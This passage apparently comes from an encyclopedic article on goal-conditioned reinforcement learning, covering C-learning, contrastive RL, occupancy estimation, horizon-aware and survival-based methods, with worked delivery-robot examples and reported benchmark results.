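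These comparisons rescaled each method's predictions to add up to 1, so scale alone doesn't explain Q-learning's larger error. Without the rescaling, C-learning's predictions still added up to 1, but Q-learning's always added up to less. Eysenbach and colleagues had expected this from the training targets. When the next-step output is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, C-learning's target is 0.78, while Q-learning's is 0.72, the output multiplied by γ.

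The shortfall also depends on the *relabelling ratio* λ, the fraction of training goals that are random states instead of next states. If an agent can never leave whichever of 25 states it is in, its true occupancy of that state is 1. With γ = 0.9, solving the Q-learning equation gives about 0.996 if half the goals are random, 0.93 if 95% are, and 0.72 if 99% are. (The C-learning paper's appendix uses the same kind of example, but its target probabilities don't add up to 1, and it wrongly concludes that the Q-value is above 1.) The shortfall was also largest at high λ in the grid experiment.

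Yet Q-learning made its best predictions at high values of λ, and C-learning explains where the best value lies. In the C-learning objective, the next state has weight 1 − γ and a random state has weight 1 + γw. The average of w over random states is 1, because p⁺ adds up to 1 over all states, so the two weights average 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Random states therefore have a share of

λ = (1 + γ)/2

of the total weight, which is 0.95 when γ = 0.9. (The paper once misprints this as (1 − γ)/2, which would be 0.05.) Eysenbach and colleagues tested the formula on the grid with five runs for each value of λ, and it closely predicted the best ratio across a wide range of discount factors. Q-learning with a ratio far from the best value did worse than a guess that every state is equally likely. Even with the best ratio, it was less accurate than C-learning. In a simulated maze, choosing the ratio well halved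 the agent's final distance from the goal, and the formula gave a good estimate of the best value there too.

They also tested predictions for three simulated walking and running robots. The baseline model predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in as the next input. It was accurate over short horizons but got worse as the discount factor rose, probably because small errors accumulated. C-learning's predictions stayed accurate at high discount factors, since the classifier compares the present directly with states far in the future.

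### Robot tasks

Eysenbach and colleagues compared C-learning with several versions of Q-learning on eight simulated goal-reaching tasks, such as moving a robot arm's gripper to a target and moving a pen with a robot hand. The versions of Q-learning differed in how they chose training goals. The researchers measured the distance from the goal at the end of each attempt. C-learning was competitive with the best alternative on every task, and much better on those in which an arm had to move an object, such as opening a drawer. It also learned to adjust its grip without a hand-designed reward for doing so.

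C-learning doesn't need a relabelling ratio, but it did need a cap on its importance weights. The classifier was often overconfident, which made the weights very large, so Eysenbach and colleagues capped them at 2 for most tasks and at 50 for the rest. With a cap of 2, a next-step output of 0.99 has the same effect as one of 0.67. The odds then no longer match the true density ratio for goals that are much more common in the agent's future than in its memory. This is a more serious problem for interpreting the output as a probability than for performance. Later tests found that the exact cap made little difference to performance, which suggests that the policy depends more on the ranking of actions than on accurate densities.

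On two of the tasks, pushing an object and opening a drawer, training also included positive examples from the futures of earlier policies. These examples bias the estimate towards the agent's past behaviour, but they reduce the random error that large weights cause. Including them made no difference on many tasks but was crucial for some of the arm tasks.

### Later work

*C-Planning* (Zhang, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) uses the classifier to help an agent practise reaching distant goals. During training, the agent first travels to a *waypoint*, an intermediate state from its memory. It picks waypoints in proportion to the odds of getting from the start to the waypoint multiplied by the odds of getting from there to the goal. A waypoint with classifier outputs of 0.8 for both legs has odds of 4 for each, so it scores 4 × 4 = 16, while one with outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 9 × 1 = 9.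 Trained this way, the agent learned tasks that earlier goal-conditioned methods had failed to learn, such as moving two pucks to their targets in turn. It doesn't need waypoints after training, so running the finished policy takes no extra computation.

In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues described C-learning as part of a wider family of contrastive methods, which learn to distinguish related pairs of examples from unrelated ones. A simpler contrastive method, trained on recorded futures without the recursion, did better than C-learning on some tasks and worse on others. A combination of the two was consistently among the best methods.

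The C-learning paper had also argued that nobody could say what relabelled Q-learning optimizes in continuous spaces. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, disagree. They show that when the reward is −1 before the goal and 0 at the goal, the Q-value can be defined as a negative step count:

Q = −(Σ γ^d p_d d) / (Σ γ^d p_d).

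Here p_d is the density of being at the goal d steps after the next state. The formula averages over possible delays, weighting each by its discounted density, so it remains well defined even though an exact hit has probability zero. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the reward of −1 and 0 was crucial to success, and both versions tested with rewards of 0 and 1 did much worse. On four of five other tasks with a limited set of actions, however, the two reward schemes performed about equally well.

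This gives Q-learning a clear objective in continuous spaces, but the definition leaves out the risk of failure because dividing by the total discounted density at the goal cancels the chance of never arriving. The delivery robot's route past the stairs would have the same step count even if the robot fell nine times in ten. Ordinary Q-learning with this reward does account for the falls if its training data include them in the right proportion, because a robot at the foot of the stairs keeps receiving −1. The step count is therefore a good description of what Q-learning optimizes only when the agent is sure to arrive.

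Zheng and colleagues developed a more accurate classifier than C-learning. It keeps the recursion and the importance weights but replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one, in which the network picks the true future state from a list of candidates. On a small grid with known probabilities, it needed about 77,000 recorded moves to match the accuracy C-learning reached with 10 million. Zheng and colleagues tested three differences between the methods separately and attribute the gain to the multiple-choice question. On the harder tasks in a set of simulated robot-arm problems, the new method's median success rate was twice that of the strongest earlier method.

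Recent work estimates occupancy in other ways. *ChronoSRL* (2026) predicts the chance of being in the goal region separately for each future step, and combines this with a prediction of when the agent first arrives. *FOCA* (2026) uses occupancy to train robot models that take camera images and written instructions as input. Its estimate covers the future states of the people or robots that gave the demonstrations. It doesn't depend on the next action, so it can't be used to rank actions as C-learning's output can.

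In *Geometric Time Score Estimators*, Venugopal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well current methods estimate occupancy. They warn that classifiers like C-learning's can give highly variable estimates when states have many coordinates, and unstable ones when the data cover the environment poorly. In a simulated maze whose states have two coordinates, they used seven existing methods to rank 16 possible actions for each of 500 pairs of state and goal. They compared these rankings with the true densities under the policy that had collected the data, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. C-learning wasn't included, but a close relative, contrastive reinforcement learning, scored 0.56 for nearby goals and 0.14 for distant ones. An agent that always took the action this method ranked highest reached its goal in 3% of attempts, and agents that used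 the other six methods never reached theirs.

Their own method starts from random noise with a known density and gradually transforms it into the distribution of future states. A network learns how fast the logarithm of the density changes along the way, and adding up these changes gives the density at the end. Like C-learning, the method splits the future into the next state and everything after it. Its correlations were 0.63 for nearby goals and 0.55 for distant ones, and the agent succeeded in 38% of attempts. The success rates come from only five test goals in one maze, and the agents chose among actions suggested by a copy of the data-collecting policy instead of training a better policy. The ranking test is broader and shows that an occupancy estimate can be fairly reliable near the goal but little better than chance far from it.

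## Contrastive reinforcement learning

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the importance weights that C-learning needs to predict one policy's future from other policies' actions. It takes states from later in each recorded trajectory and trains two networks to recognize them. The networks' combined output serves as the critic, so the agent doesn't need a reward signal or a recursive update.

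### Two encoders and one score

The first network, or *encoder*, turns a state and an action into a list of numbers φ(s, a). The second turns a goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length, which was 64 in most of the experiments. The critic is the inner product of the two lists,

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g),

which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, as in the networks of Schaul and colleagues. The score can be any positive or negative number.

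The agent draws positive examples as in C-learning, by picking a state from later in the same trajectory, with the number of steps ahead drawn from a geometric distribution. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, that state is 100 steps ahead on average. For negative examples, the agent reuses the future states it drew for the other moves in the batch, most of which come from other trajectories. A batch of 256 moves therefore gives 256 positive pairs and 65,280 negative ones, although the networks encode only 256 moves and 256 future states.

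The training objective is the same as in Monte Carlo C-learning. The classifier now outputs σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which converts the score f to a number between 0 and 1. A third network, the *actor*, takes a state and a goal and learns to choose actions with high scores. The agent alternates between fitting the critic, improving the actor and collecting new trajectories.

### Why the score is a value

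The proof has two parts. The first shows that the Q-function equals the goal's discounted occupancy. The reward at step t is 1 − γ times the probability that the next state is the goal, so

Q(s, a, g) = E[Σ (1 − γ) γ^t P(s_(t+1) = g | s_t, a_t)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The probability inside the sum depends on where the agent is at step t. Averaging it over all possible trajectories up to step t gives the unconditional probability of being at the goal at step t + 1. The expression then becomes (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_(t+1) = g), which is the occupancy counted from the next state. In continuous spaces, the same steps work with densities in place of probabilities.

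The printed proof counts from the current state instead of the next one and drops a factor of γ when renumbering the steps. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng et al.) counts from the next state, which makes the equality exact. The missing factor doesn't change which action is best.

The second part finds the best critic. The ideal odds are the same as in C-learning, p⁺(x | s, a)/p(x). Here the odds σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) equal e^f, so

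f*(s, a, x) = log(p⁺(x | s, a) / p(x)).

The best score is thus the logarithm of the ratio of the goal's occupancy to its frequency among the random states. A score of 0 means that the goal is as common after the move as it is among the random states. In the earlier example, where the dock makes up a tenth of the random states, the best scores at γ = 0.9 are log 6.48 ≈ 1.87 for going east and log 5.31 ≈ 1.67 for going north.

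### One batch by hand

Suppose the encoders output two numbers each and the batch contains three moves:

- The robot moves east from the start, and the sampled future state is the dock.
- It moves east from the wet square and later lies at the foot of the stairs.
- It moves north from the start, on a trip to the print room, and the sampled future state is the print room.

The untrained encoders turn the moves into (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, −1), and the places into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The inner products are:

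| Move | Dock | Foot of the stairs | Print room |
|---|---|---|---|
| East from the start | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| East from the wet square | 0 | **2** | −2 |
| North from the start | 2 | −1 | **3** |

The bold scores belong to the positive pairs. Training raises positive scores and lowers negative ones. The gradient with respect to a score has magnitude 1 − σ(f) for a positive pair, from the term log σ(f), and σ(f) for a negative pair, from the term log(1 − σ(f)). The largest magnitude in this batch is 0.88, on the negative score of 2 for going north and ending at the dock. The magnitude for the positive score of 3 is only 0.05 because that score is already high.

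The update for the third move multiplies each of the three place vectors by its force and adds the results, which gives about (−0.83, −0.32). With a step size of 0.5, the move's vector changes from (2, −1) to (1.58, −1.16). If the place vectors stay fixed, the move's dock score drops to 1.58 and its print-room score drops from 3 to 2.74. The print-room score drops even though that is a positive pair, because the dock and print-room vectors point partly in the same direction.

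In this batch, the dock is a negative example for going north, although the dry route leads there. This is intended. In other batches, the dock is the positive example for a northward move, and over many batches the score settles where the updates that raise it balance those that lower it.

### Limits of the probability reading

As with C-learning, recovering an occupancy from the score requires knowing how common the goal is in the memory. The batch design adds another offset. The code printed in the paper weights every pair equally, so with 256 moves the negatives outnumber the positives 255 to 1. This lowers every optimal score by log 255, or about 5.5, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The score for going east becomes −3.67 and σ(f) becomes 0.025, even though the robot reaches the dock four times in five after that move.

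A variant of the method trains the network on the multiple-choice question instead, and the offset can then differ between actions. Adding 5 to every score in one row of the table doesn't change the network's choice within that row, so training doesn't correct it. An action could therefore score highly for every goal without making any goal more likely. Eysenbach and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps these row offsets close to zero.

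A more serious problem is that the critic describes an average of policies. The recorded futures come from trips with many different commands, so

p⁺(x | s, a) = Σ P(g | s, a) p⁺(x | s, a, g), summed over the commanded goals g.

Here P(g | s, a) is the fraction of recorded (s, a) moves that the agent made while pursuing g. C-learning's classifier instead describes the policy that is trying to reach x.

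The averaging can make the robot choose the wrong direction. At γ = 0.97, a robot on its way to the dock should go north, because the dock's occupancy is 0.833 going north and 0.753 going east past the stairs. But suppose half of the recorded northward moves belong to print-room trips that never pass the dock, while all the eastward moves belong to dock trips. The dock's average occupancy after a northward move is then 0.416, so the critic scores east higher. The error can grow, because once the robot goes east on dock trips, nearly all new northward moves come from print-room trips, which further lowers the dock's score for going north.

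The paper's convergence proof handles this with a filter. For each recorded stretch of trajectory, the filter compares how likely the policy was to produce it under the commanded goal and under the state it reached. If the ratio differs from 1 by more than ε, the agent discards the example. With a table instead of networks and a perfect critic, one round of training can lower the expected return by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198ε at γ = 0.99. Since the return here is a probability, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005, which makes the filter very strict. Filtering sometimes hurt performance in tests, and Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

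The actor maximizes the logarithm of the ratio. For a single state and goal, taking the logarithm does not change which action scores highest. But a single network is trained for all goals, and under the logarithm, raising an occupancy from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as raising one from 0.4 to 0.8. The logarithm also matters if a designer subtracts a penalty from the score.

### The original results

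Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, a maze and a four-legged "ant" robot. They compared it with Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, with imitation of past actions that led to the goal, and with a model that estimates the density of future states directly. An arm task counted as a success if the arm or object came within 5 centimetres of the goal.

When the agents observed coordinates, only the contrastive method solved the hardest task, moving a block from one bin to another. From camera images, it succeeded in fewer than half its attempts at this task and at one pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either. The density model did best with the ant, whose goal was only a position on the floor. A follow-up experiment varied the number of goal coordinates in a pushing task from one to seven, and the contrastive method performed best with four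 or more. This fits the idea that a ratio is easier to learn than a density when goals are complex.

The learned policies could be brittle. An image-based pushing policy succeeded in 78% of attempts in its original surroundings, 73% when the object changed from black to red, and 0% when the table changed from white to yellow.

### Combining different trips

The critic in Zheng and colleagues' method takes the commanded goal as a separate input, which avoids the averaging problem. Its recursion also lets it join parts of different trajectories. In one grid test, 95% of the recorded paths between two points were long and 5% were short. The recursive method found the short path, but the original contrastive method did not.

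The recursive method also needs less data than its non-recursive counterpart. On the small grid where it outperformed C-learning, it needed about 6,500 recorded moves to match the accuracy that the counterpart reached with 10 million. In simulated robot-arm tasks where a tenth of the observations were corrupted, its success rates stayed high, while those of the strongest competitor, whose derivation assumes a deterministic environment, dropped sharply.

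Both contrastive methods also learned to steer the ant through mazes from a fixed set of recordings alone. The table gives success rates in percent. Implicit Q-learning is a strong general method for learning from recordings.

| Maze and recordings | Imitation | Implicit Q-learning | Original contrastive | Recursive contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.4 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| Small, diverse | 60.9 | 62.2 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
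| Medium | 58.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 86.8 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 |
| Large | 32.4 | 39.6 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 47.5 | 54.1 | 55.6 |

The original method beats implicit Q-learning on five of the six datasets. The recursion adds 5 to 14 points in the small and medium mazes but almost nothing in the large ones, where joining trajectories should help most.

### Real robot arms

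Camera images from a real robot were a harder test, and the original implementation needed changes to handle them. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) identified which changes mattered, using a version with C-learning's recursion. On a simulated drawer task, a small image network succeeded 81% of the time and a much larger one 28%, probably because the larger one overfitted. Initializing the last layer of each encoder with weights very close to zero raised success from 33% to 82%. Randomly cropping the images and rescaling the signals inside the networks were also critical.

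They then trained a real arm entirely from recordings of household tasks and gave it a single image of each goal. The arm succeeded in six of ten attempts both at placing a spoon and at pushing a can to the right spot, while implicit Q-learning and imitation made no progress on either task. All three methods did about equally well at simply reaching for a toy eggplant. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but the gap to the other methods is large.

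A simulated example suggests one reason for the gap. Implicit Q-learning gave a high value to an image in which the gripper was in the right place but the object wasn't, while the stabilized contrastive critic gave it a low value. An agent that follows the implicit Q-learning values can learn to match the arm's pose in the goal image and leave the object where it is.

### Exploring with a single hard goal

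Goal-conditioned agents usually practise on a mix of easy and hard goals. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, always commanded the hardest goal while collecting data. The actor still trained on many goals from the memory, but nobody had to supply easier ones. The tasks were crossing a spiral maze and using a robot arm to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins and insert a peg into a hole. A random agent never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or in 400,000 attempts at the maze.

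The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It did considerably better than the same algorithm with a human-designed range of goals. Standard methods, including one that received a detailed progress reward, rarely reached the goals. Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up.

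Liu and colleagues don't have a theory of why this works. Their experiments rule out the simple explanation that the agent specializes in the one goal, since training the actor only on that goal made performance worse. The two separate encoders seem to matter, because exploration was no longer effective when a single network processed the state, action and goal together.

In the bin task, one training run produced a policy that pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin. Another run produced a policy that picked the block up and dropped it gently. Both counted as successes because the agent only had to come close enough to the goal once. During training, agents also punched the lid to flip it over and knocked the peg against the box. Such behaviour does no harm in simulation, and the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid it if the object still ends up in the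 right place.

The main comparisons in the other contrastive papers also leave out damage, collisions and excessive force. They measure success, distance to the goal or return, so a buyer can't tell from a higher success rate which robot would break fewer things.

### Imitating a demonstrator's goal

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026; first posted October 2025) uses a contrastive policy to imitate a demonstration not seen in training. The agent first practises without rewards or demonstrations, choosing states it has rarely visited as goals. It then watches one demonstration, infers the demonstrator's goal, and uses its policy to reach that goal without further training.

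The inference has to allow for how hard each goal is to reach. Suppose a demonstrator in one room keeps trying a door that opens half the time, and stays in the next room after getting through. At γ = 0.5, the demonstrator spends two thirds of its discounted time in the first room. An earlier method, forward-backward representations, infers rewards from the time spent in each state, so it would identify the first room as the goal and its policy would stay there. Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method infers the right goals if demonstrators choose actions the way it assumes.

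In simulated tasks with an ant and several robot arms, their agent earned a larger share of the expert's return than forward-backward representations did, even when the latter were trained on the expert's data. The experts were contrastive policies, which may have favoured a contrastive imitator. However, the agent also came closer than the earlier methods to matching experts that had ordinary rewards for running, jumping and flipping. For these tasks, the goals included the ant's speed and rotation as well as its position.

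Copying only the goal discards the demonstrator's reasons for choosing a route. For example, a delivery robot that watched someone carry a parcel to the dock along a dry corridor would infer that the goal was the dock, but might take the stairs to get there. Wantlin and colleagues write that using the method in safety-critical settings would require further research.

### Pretraining large robot models

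Contrastive critics may also scale better than ordinary Q-learning. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that contrastive reinforcement learning trains stably in networks more than a thousand layers deep, where the usual Q-learning losses provide no useful signal. In *PRTS*, Zhang and colleagues cite this result as one reason to add a contrastive loss to the training of a robot model with about four billion parameters. The model learns from recorded demonstrations and takes written instructions as its goals.

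*PRTS* outperformed two earlier robot models, π0 and π0.5, after all three were fine-tuned on the same data for eleven tasks with a two-armed robot. With 20 trials per task, *PRTS* succeeded 95.9% of the time, against 85.5% for π0.5 and 67.3% for π0. On a two-minute office task, it succeeded 95% of the time, against 40% for π0.5. The robot could attempt a grasp up to five times in each trial, so a successful trial could include several failed grasps.

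The three models differ in more than the contrastive loss, so a better test of the loss is to train *PRTS* without it. On a standard simulated benchmark, the loss raised average success only from 97.8% to 98.4%. It helped much more with new instructions in familiar scenes, raising success from 20.1% to 31.5%. With altered objects, success fell slightly, from 84.5% to 82.3%. These results suggest the loss teaches the model useful features. They don't test whether the critic's values are accurate, because the model doesn't use the critic to rank actions. Instead, a separate network learns to produce the actions by imitation after pretraining.

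*PRTS* also learns values that leave out the risk of failure. An instruction stays the same throughout a demonstration, so there is no future state to sample as a goal. Zhang and colleagues instead weight each move by γ^(T − t), where T − t is the number of steps left in the demonstration. This weight matches the discounted chance of success only if the demonstrator always succeeds, and their proof assumes a deterministic expert. A delivery robot that learned this way only from successful crossings of the wet floor would value the route at 0.9³ = 0.729, as if the floor were dry, instead of 0.583.

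## Reaching the goal surely or reaching it soon

If an agent stays at the goal once it arrives, its value depends only on how likely it is to arrive and how soon. An action that improves one of these can worsen the other. The delivery robot can reach the dock in three moves with probability 0.8 or in seven moves with certainty, and the discount factor determines which option it prefers. Other methods count steps, set a time limit, or estimate the chance of arrival at each future step.

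### Why average step counts mislead

Minimizing the expected number of steps to the goal, instead of discounting, fails when there is any chance of never arriving, because the expected number is then infinite, as on the wet floor. A route that fails once in a thousand trips therefore scores the same as one that fails every second trip. Infinite values also make training difficult. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) notes that when every step has a reward of -1, the correct value of an unreachable goal is minus infinity, which a standard network can't represent. Limiting the values to a fixed range made the networks hard to train.

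Many methods avoid an infinite average by averaging only over attempts that reached the goal. For example, *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) uses the average number of steps between two states in episodes where the agent visited both. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) shows how this fails in a toy problem. One action reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise leads to a trap. Another action always reaches the goal in two steps. Among attempts that reach the goal, the first action averages one step and the second averages two, whatever p is. An agent that minimizes this average therefore takes the risky action even if it fails nine times in ten.

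With γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, the risky action is worth −90.1 and the safe one −1.99. Akella proves that the loss from choosing wrongly, γ(γ − p)/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Some of this growth comes from the scale of the rewards, since the worst possible return, −1/(1 − γ), also grows in magnitude. Discounted hitting values lie between 0 and 1, so the loss on that scale can never exceed 1. Here they are 0.099 for the risky action and 0.980 for the safe one, so choosing wrongly loses 0.88, which is still most of the value available.

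These averages can also be inconsistent with each other. In Akella's second example, the agent has no control over its moves. With p = 1/2, it goes from state 1 to state 2 half the time, and from there it is equally likely to reach the goal in one step or get trapped. The other half of the time, it follows a three-step path that always reaches the goal. Among runs that arrive, the average is 1 step from state 1 to state 2 and 1 step from state 2 to the goal, but 2.67 steps from state 1 to the goal, because most arrivals come by the longer path. The shortest distance between two states can't exceed the total distance through a third, and optimal goal-reaching values obey the same rule. The averages therefore can't be the optimal values for any reward.

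If the agent is certain to arrive, step counts and discounted values are closely related:

log E[γ^T] ≥ −E[T] log(1/γ).

A short expected time thus guarantees a minimum discounted value, and a policy that always takes the same number of steps gets exactly that minimum. Expected time and discounted value can still rank policies differently when the arrival time varies. Suppose one policy arrives at step 2 or step 30 with equal probability, and another always arrives at step 12. The second has the lower average, 12 steps against 16, but at γ = 0.9 the first has the higher discounted value, 0.426 against 0.282. This happens because most of the value is already gone by step 12, so arriving at step 30 instead loses less than arriving at step 2 gains.

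### Estimating the chance of success at each step

Akella's alternative, Distributional NCE, gives the contrastive critic several outputs instead of one. (NCE stands for noise-contrastive estimation, the general technique behind C-learning's classifier.) Output H compares states exactly H steps ahead with random states from the memory. Its ideal odds are

O_H = P(s_(t+H) = g | s, a) / p(g).

The last of the h outputs covers all steps from h onwards. The agent then combines the odds into a single score,

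(1 − γ)(O_1 + γO_2 + … + γ^(h−2) O_(h−1)) + γ^(h−1) O_h,

which is the ratio of occupancy to goal frequency that the original contrastive critic estimates. The experiments used 21 outputs, and varying the number from 11 to 101 made little difference.

An ordinary distance classifier's outputs must add up to 1, as if the agent were sure to arrive. It would rank an action that reaches the goal after one step with probability 0.01, and never later, above an action that puts the agent at the goal at every step with certainty. In Distributional NCE, each output is a separate probability that the agent is at the goal at a given step, so all of them can be low. They can also all be high, because an agent can reach the goal and stay there.

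Suppose again that the delivery robot stays at the dock and that the dock makes up a tenth of the memory. The odds for going east are 0 for the first two steps and 8 from the third onwards. The odds for going north are 0 for the first six steps and 10 from the seventh onwards. An engineer could see from these numbers that east is better only for deadlines before the seventh step. However, the policy uses only the combined score, so at γ = 0.9 the robot still goes east.

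Akella tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks. Methods based on average step counts failed at pushing a block, where a bad push can knock it off the table permanently. Distributional NCE learned all the tasks, and improved on the strongest earlier contrastive method by 24% on one pushing task and by 20% on moving a block between bins. An extra training term raised final success on the bin task by another 13%. This term is based on the fact that the chance of being at the goal in ten steps must equal the average chance, one step later, of being there in nine. It helped only when it compared predictions several steps apart.

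Part of the improvement comes from giving the critic several outputs, rather than from predicting arrival times. In one pushing task, giving the ordinary contrastive critic several outputs, all trained on the same objective, raised success by 10%. Training each output on a different step added a further 7%.

A driving task tested whether the agent could reach a given position and how quickly it did so by controlling a simulated car's acceleration and steering. Akella compared Distributional NCE with TD3, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions, and with a planner that knew exactly how the car moves.

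| Method | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional NCE | 0.85 | 37.5 |
| TD3, sparse reward | 0.80 | 59.3 |
| TD3, reward for progress | 1.00 | 20.1 |
| Planner with exact model | 1.00 | 18.5 |

Akella concludes that maximizing the likelihood of reaching the goal is a poor incentive to get there sooner, and that the discount factor alone doesn't create enough urgency in practice. The table also suggests that the agents didn't fully optimize their own objective. TD3 with a progress reward was faster and more reliable than Distributional NCE, so it would also have scored higher on the discounted hitting value, at roughly 0.82 against 0.58 if γ = 0.99 and every success took the average number of steps. The objective does reward speed, but at that discount each step of delay lowers the value by only 1%, a difference that a small error in the critic can hide.

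### Making the time limit an input

*C-Learning: Horizon-Aware Cumulative Accessibility Estimation* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem et al., 2021) uses this weakness to argue for replacing the discount factor. In its example, the best action reaches the goal in five steps and a worse one in seven. The paper gives their Q-values as 0.995 and 0.997 for a discount factor of 0.99, which would make the worse action look better. The correct values are 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 and 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932. The argument still holds, because errors of about 0.01 in opposite directions would reverse the ranking. If the value function instead estimates whether the agent can reach the goal within five steps, the correct values are 1 and 0, and only much larger errors would reverse the ranking.

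Their *cumulative accessibility function*, C\*(s, a, g, h), is the probability of reaching goal g within at most h steps if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. If the agent isn't yet at the goal and has at least one step left,

C\*(s, a, g, h) = E[max over a′ of C\*(s′, a′, g, h − 1)],

where the average is over the next state s′. Otherwise the value is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The recursion needs no discount factor, because the horizon h shrinks by one at every step. For the delivery robot with three to six moves left, going east has a value of 0.8 and going north 0. With seven moves, going north has a value of 1, so the robot takes the dry route.

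C\* never falls as the horizon h grows. With h + 1 steps available, the agent can follow its best h-step plan and then take any action. This succeeds at least as often as the h-step plan alone, so the best (h + 1)-step plan does too. The argument works only for optimal policies, since a badly trained agent could move away from the goal when it has extra steps.

Naderian and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between speed and reliability with a mouse whose goal is on the far side of a cat. Shorter paths pass closer to the cat, so the mouse is more likely to disturb it and get eaten. Training a policy with one discount factor fixes the compromise, but if the policy takes the horizon as an input, the user can choose a path after training.

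Without a deadline, the agent can choose a horizon using a reliability threshold α. It finds the highest success probability M over all the horizons it considers, then uses the shortest horizon with a success probability of at least αM. At the start, the delivery robot goes north if α is 0.9 and east if α is 0.8. Because the threshold is relative to M, an agent with α = 0.9 accepts a success probability of 0.45 when the best plan succeeds half the time. The success probability of the whole trip can also fall below αM, because the agent chooses a new horizon at every state. If it meets three shortcuts in a row, each of which works nine times in ten, it could judge each one acceptable and end up with an overall success probability of about 0.73.

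The clearest test was a frozen lake with two holes, on which the agent slips sideways in a fifth of its moves. The agent trained with C-learning took the direct path and risked falling in when it had six steps available, but went around the holes when it had 24. Two other methods, including Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, learned only one route each. However, C-learning didn't find the safe route in every training run, possibly because the agent explored the direct one more often.

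The method also did well on tasks where risk mattered less. A simulated car with limited steering reached 86% of its goals, compared with 51% for relabelled Q-learning. A robot hand moved a pen successfully in 40% of attempts, compared with 22%. The car moves deterministically, so its results reflect easier learning, not a better balance between risk and speed.

Naderian and colleagues also tried using the discount factor as an input instead of the horizon, but the car then reached only 30% of its goals. The comparison disadvantages discounting because they drew discount factors evenly from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 0.5, a goal 16 steps away has a value below 0.0001. The discounted version still had the shortest average path, 7.9 steps against 16.5, because it reached most of the easy goals and almost none of the hard ones. Like Akella's step counts, this average excludes failures.

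### Arrival times as survival data

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a death or a machine failure. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, apply it to goal-reaching, with arrival as the event. Their method, survival value learning, trains a network to estimate the *hazard* h(t), which is the chance of arriving at step t if the agent hasn't arrived before. The *survival probability* S(t) is the chance that the agent is still on its way after t steps:

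S(t) = (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2)) … (1 − h(t)).

If the agent loses 1 at every step until it arrives, its average loss at step t is S(t), and the value is the discounted sum of these losses:

V = −Σ γ^t S(t) = −(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ).

The delivery robot's hazard on the eastern route is 0.8 at the third move and 0 at every other move. S(t) is therefore 1 for t = 0, 1 and 2, and 0.2 from then on. At γ = 0.9, going east has a value of −4.17 and going north −5.22, so east ranks higher, as it does when the routes are compared by their discounted probabilities of reaching the goal, 0.583 and 0.478.

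The hazard model can also learn from attempts that stop before the agent arrives. If an attempt reaches its time limit at step c, we know only that T is greater than c, and the record is called *censored*. Training chooses the hazards that make all the records most likely, and each censored record contributes a factor of S(c) to the likelihood. Suppose five robots go east with a limit of 20 moves, four arrive at the third move, and one is still at the foot of the stairs when time runs out. The best estimate of the hazard at the third move is then 4/5, which is the true value.

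This works only if the cut-off has nothing to do with the agent's chance of arriving. If the simulator stops each attempt when the robot falls, and training treats the fall as an ordinary time limit, the fallen robot's record ends at the second move. The four robots remaining at the third move all arrive, so the estimated hazard is 1, and the eastern route looks as safe as if the floor were dry. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic failures break their assumption and would require a *competing-risks* model, which treats failure as a separate event. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies attempts that end in failure and uses the termination as a one-bit failure signal. *ChronoSRL* records a fallen robot as away from the goal for the remaining steps, so a fall lowers its estimate of time spent at the goal.

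When learning from recordings, survival value learning did best on long mazes. In the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 81% of attempts, against 12% for a method with the same two-level policy but values learned by a recursive update. With a simpler policy, it reached 45%, against 7% for contrastive reinforcement learning. Its results were weaker when the agent had to combine parts of different recordings. In one such maze, it succeeded in 31% of attempts, against 67% for the recursive method. In an ant maze with random teleporters, where outcomes depend on luck, it scored 50% and contrastive reinforcement learning scored 53%. The large gains therefore come from long distances and don't show that the method handles risk better.

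Rewarding early arrival can also cause reckless movement. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) describes a humanoid that lunges at its goal and falls over on arrival. The fall doesn't lower the value, because the hitting time depends only on when the humanoid first reaches the goal. The paper's remedy is to count an arrival only if the agent stays near the goal for several consecutive steps.

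### Language models with pass-or-fail rewards

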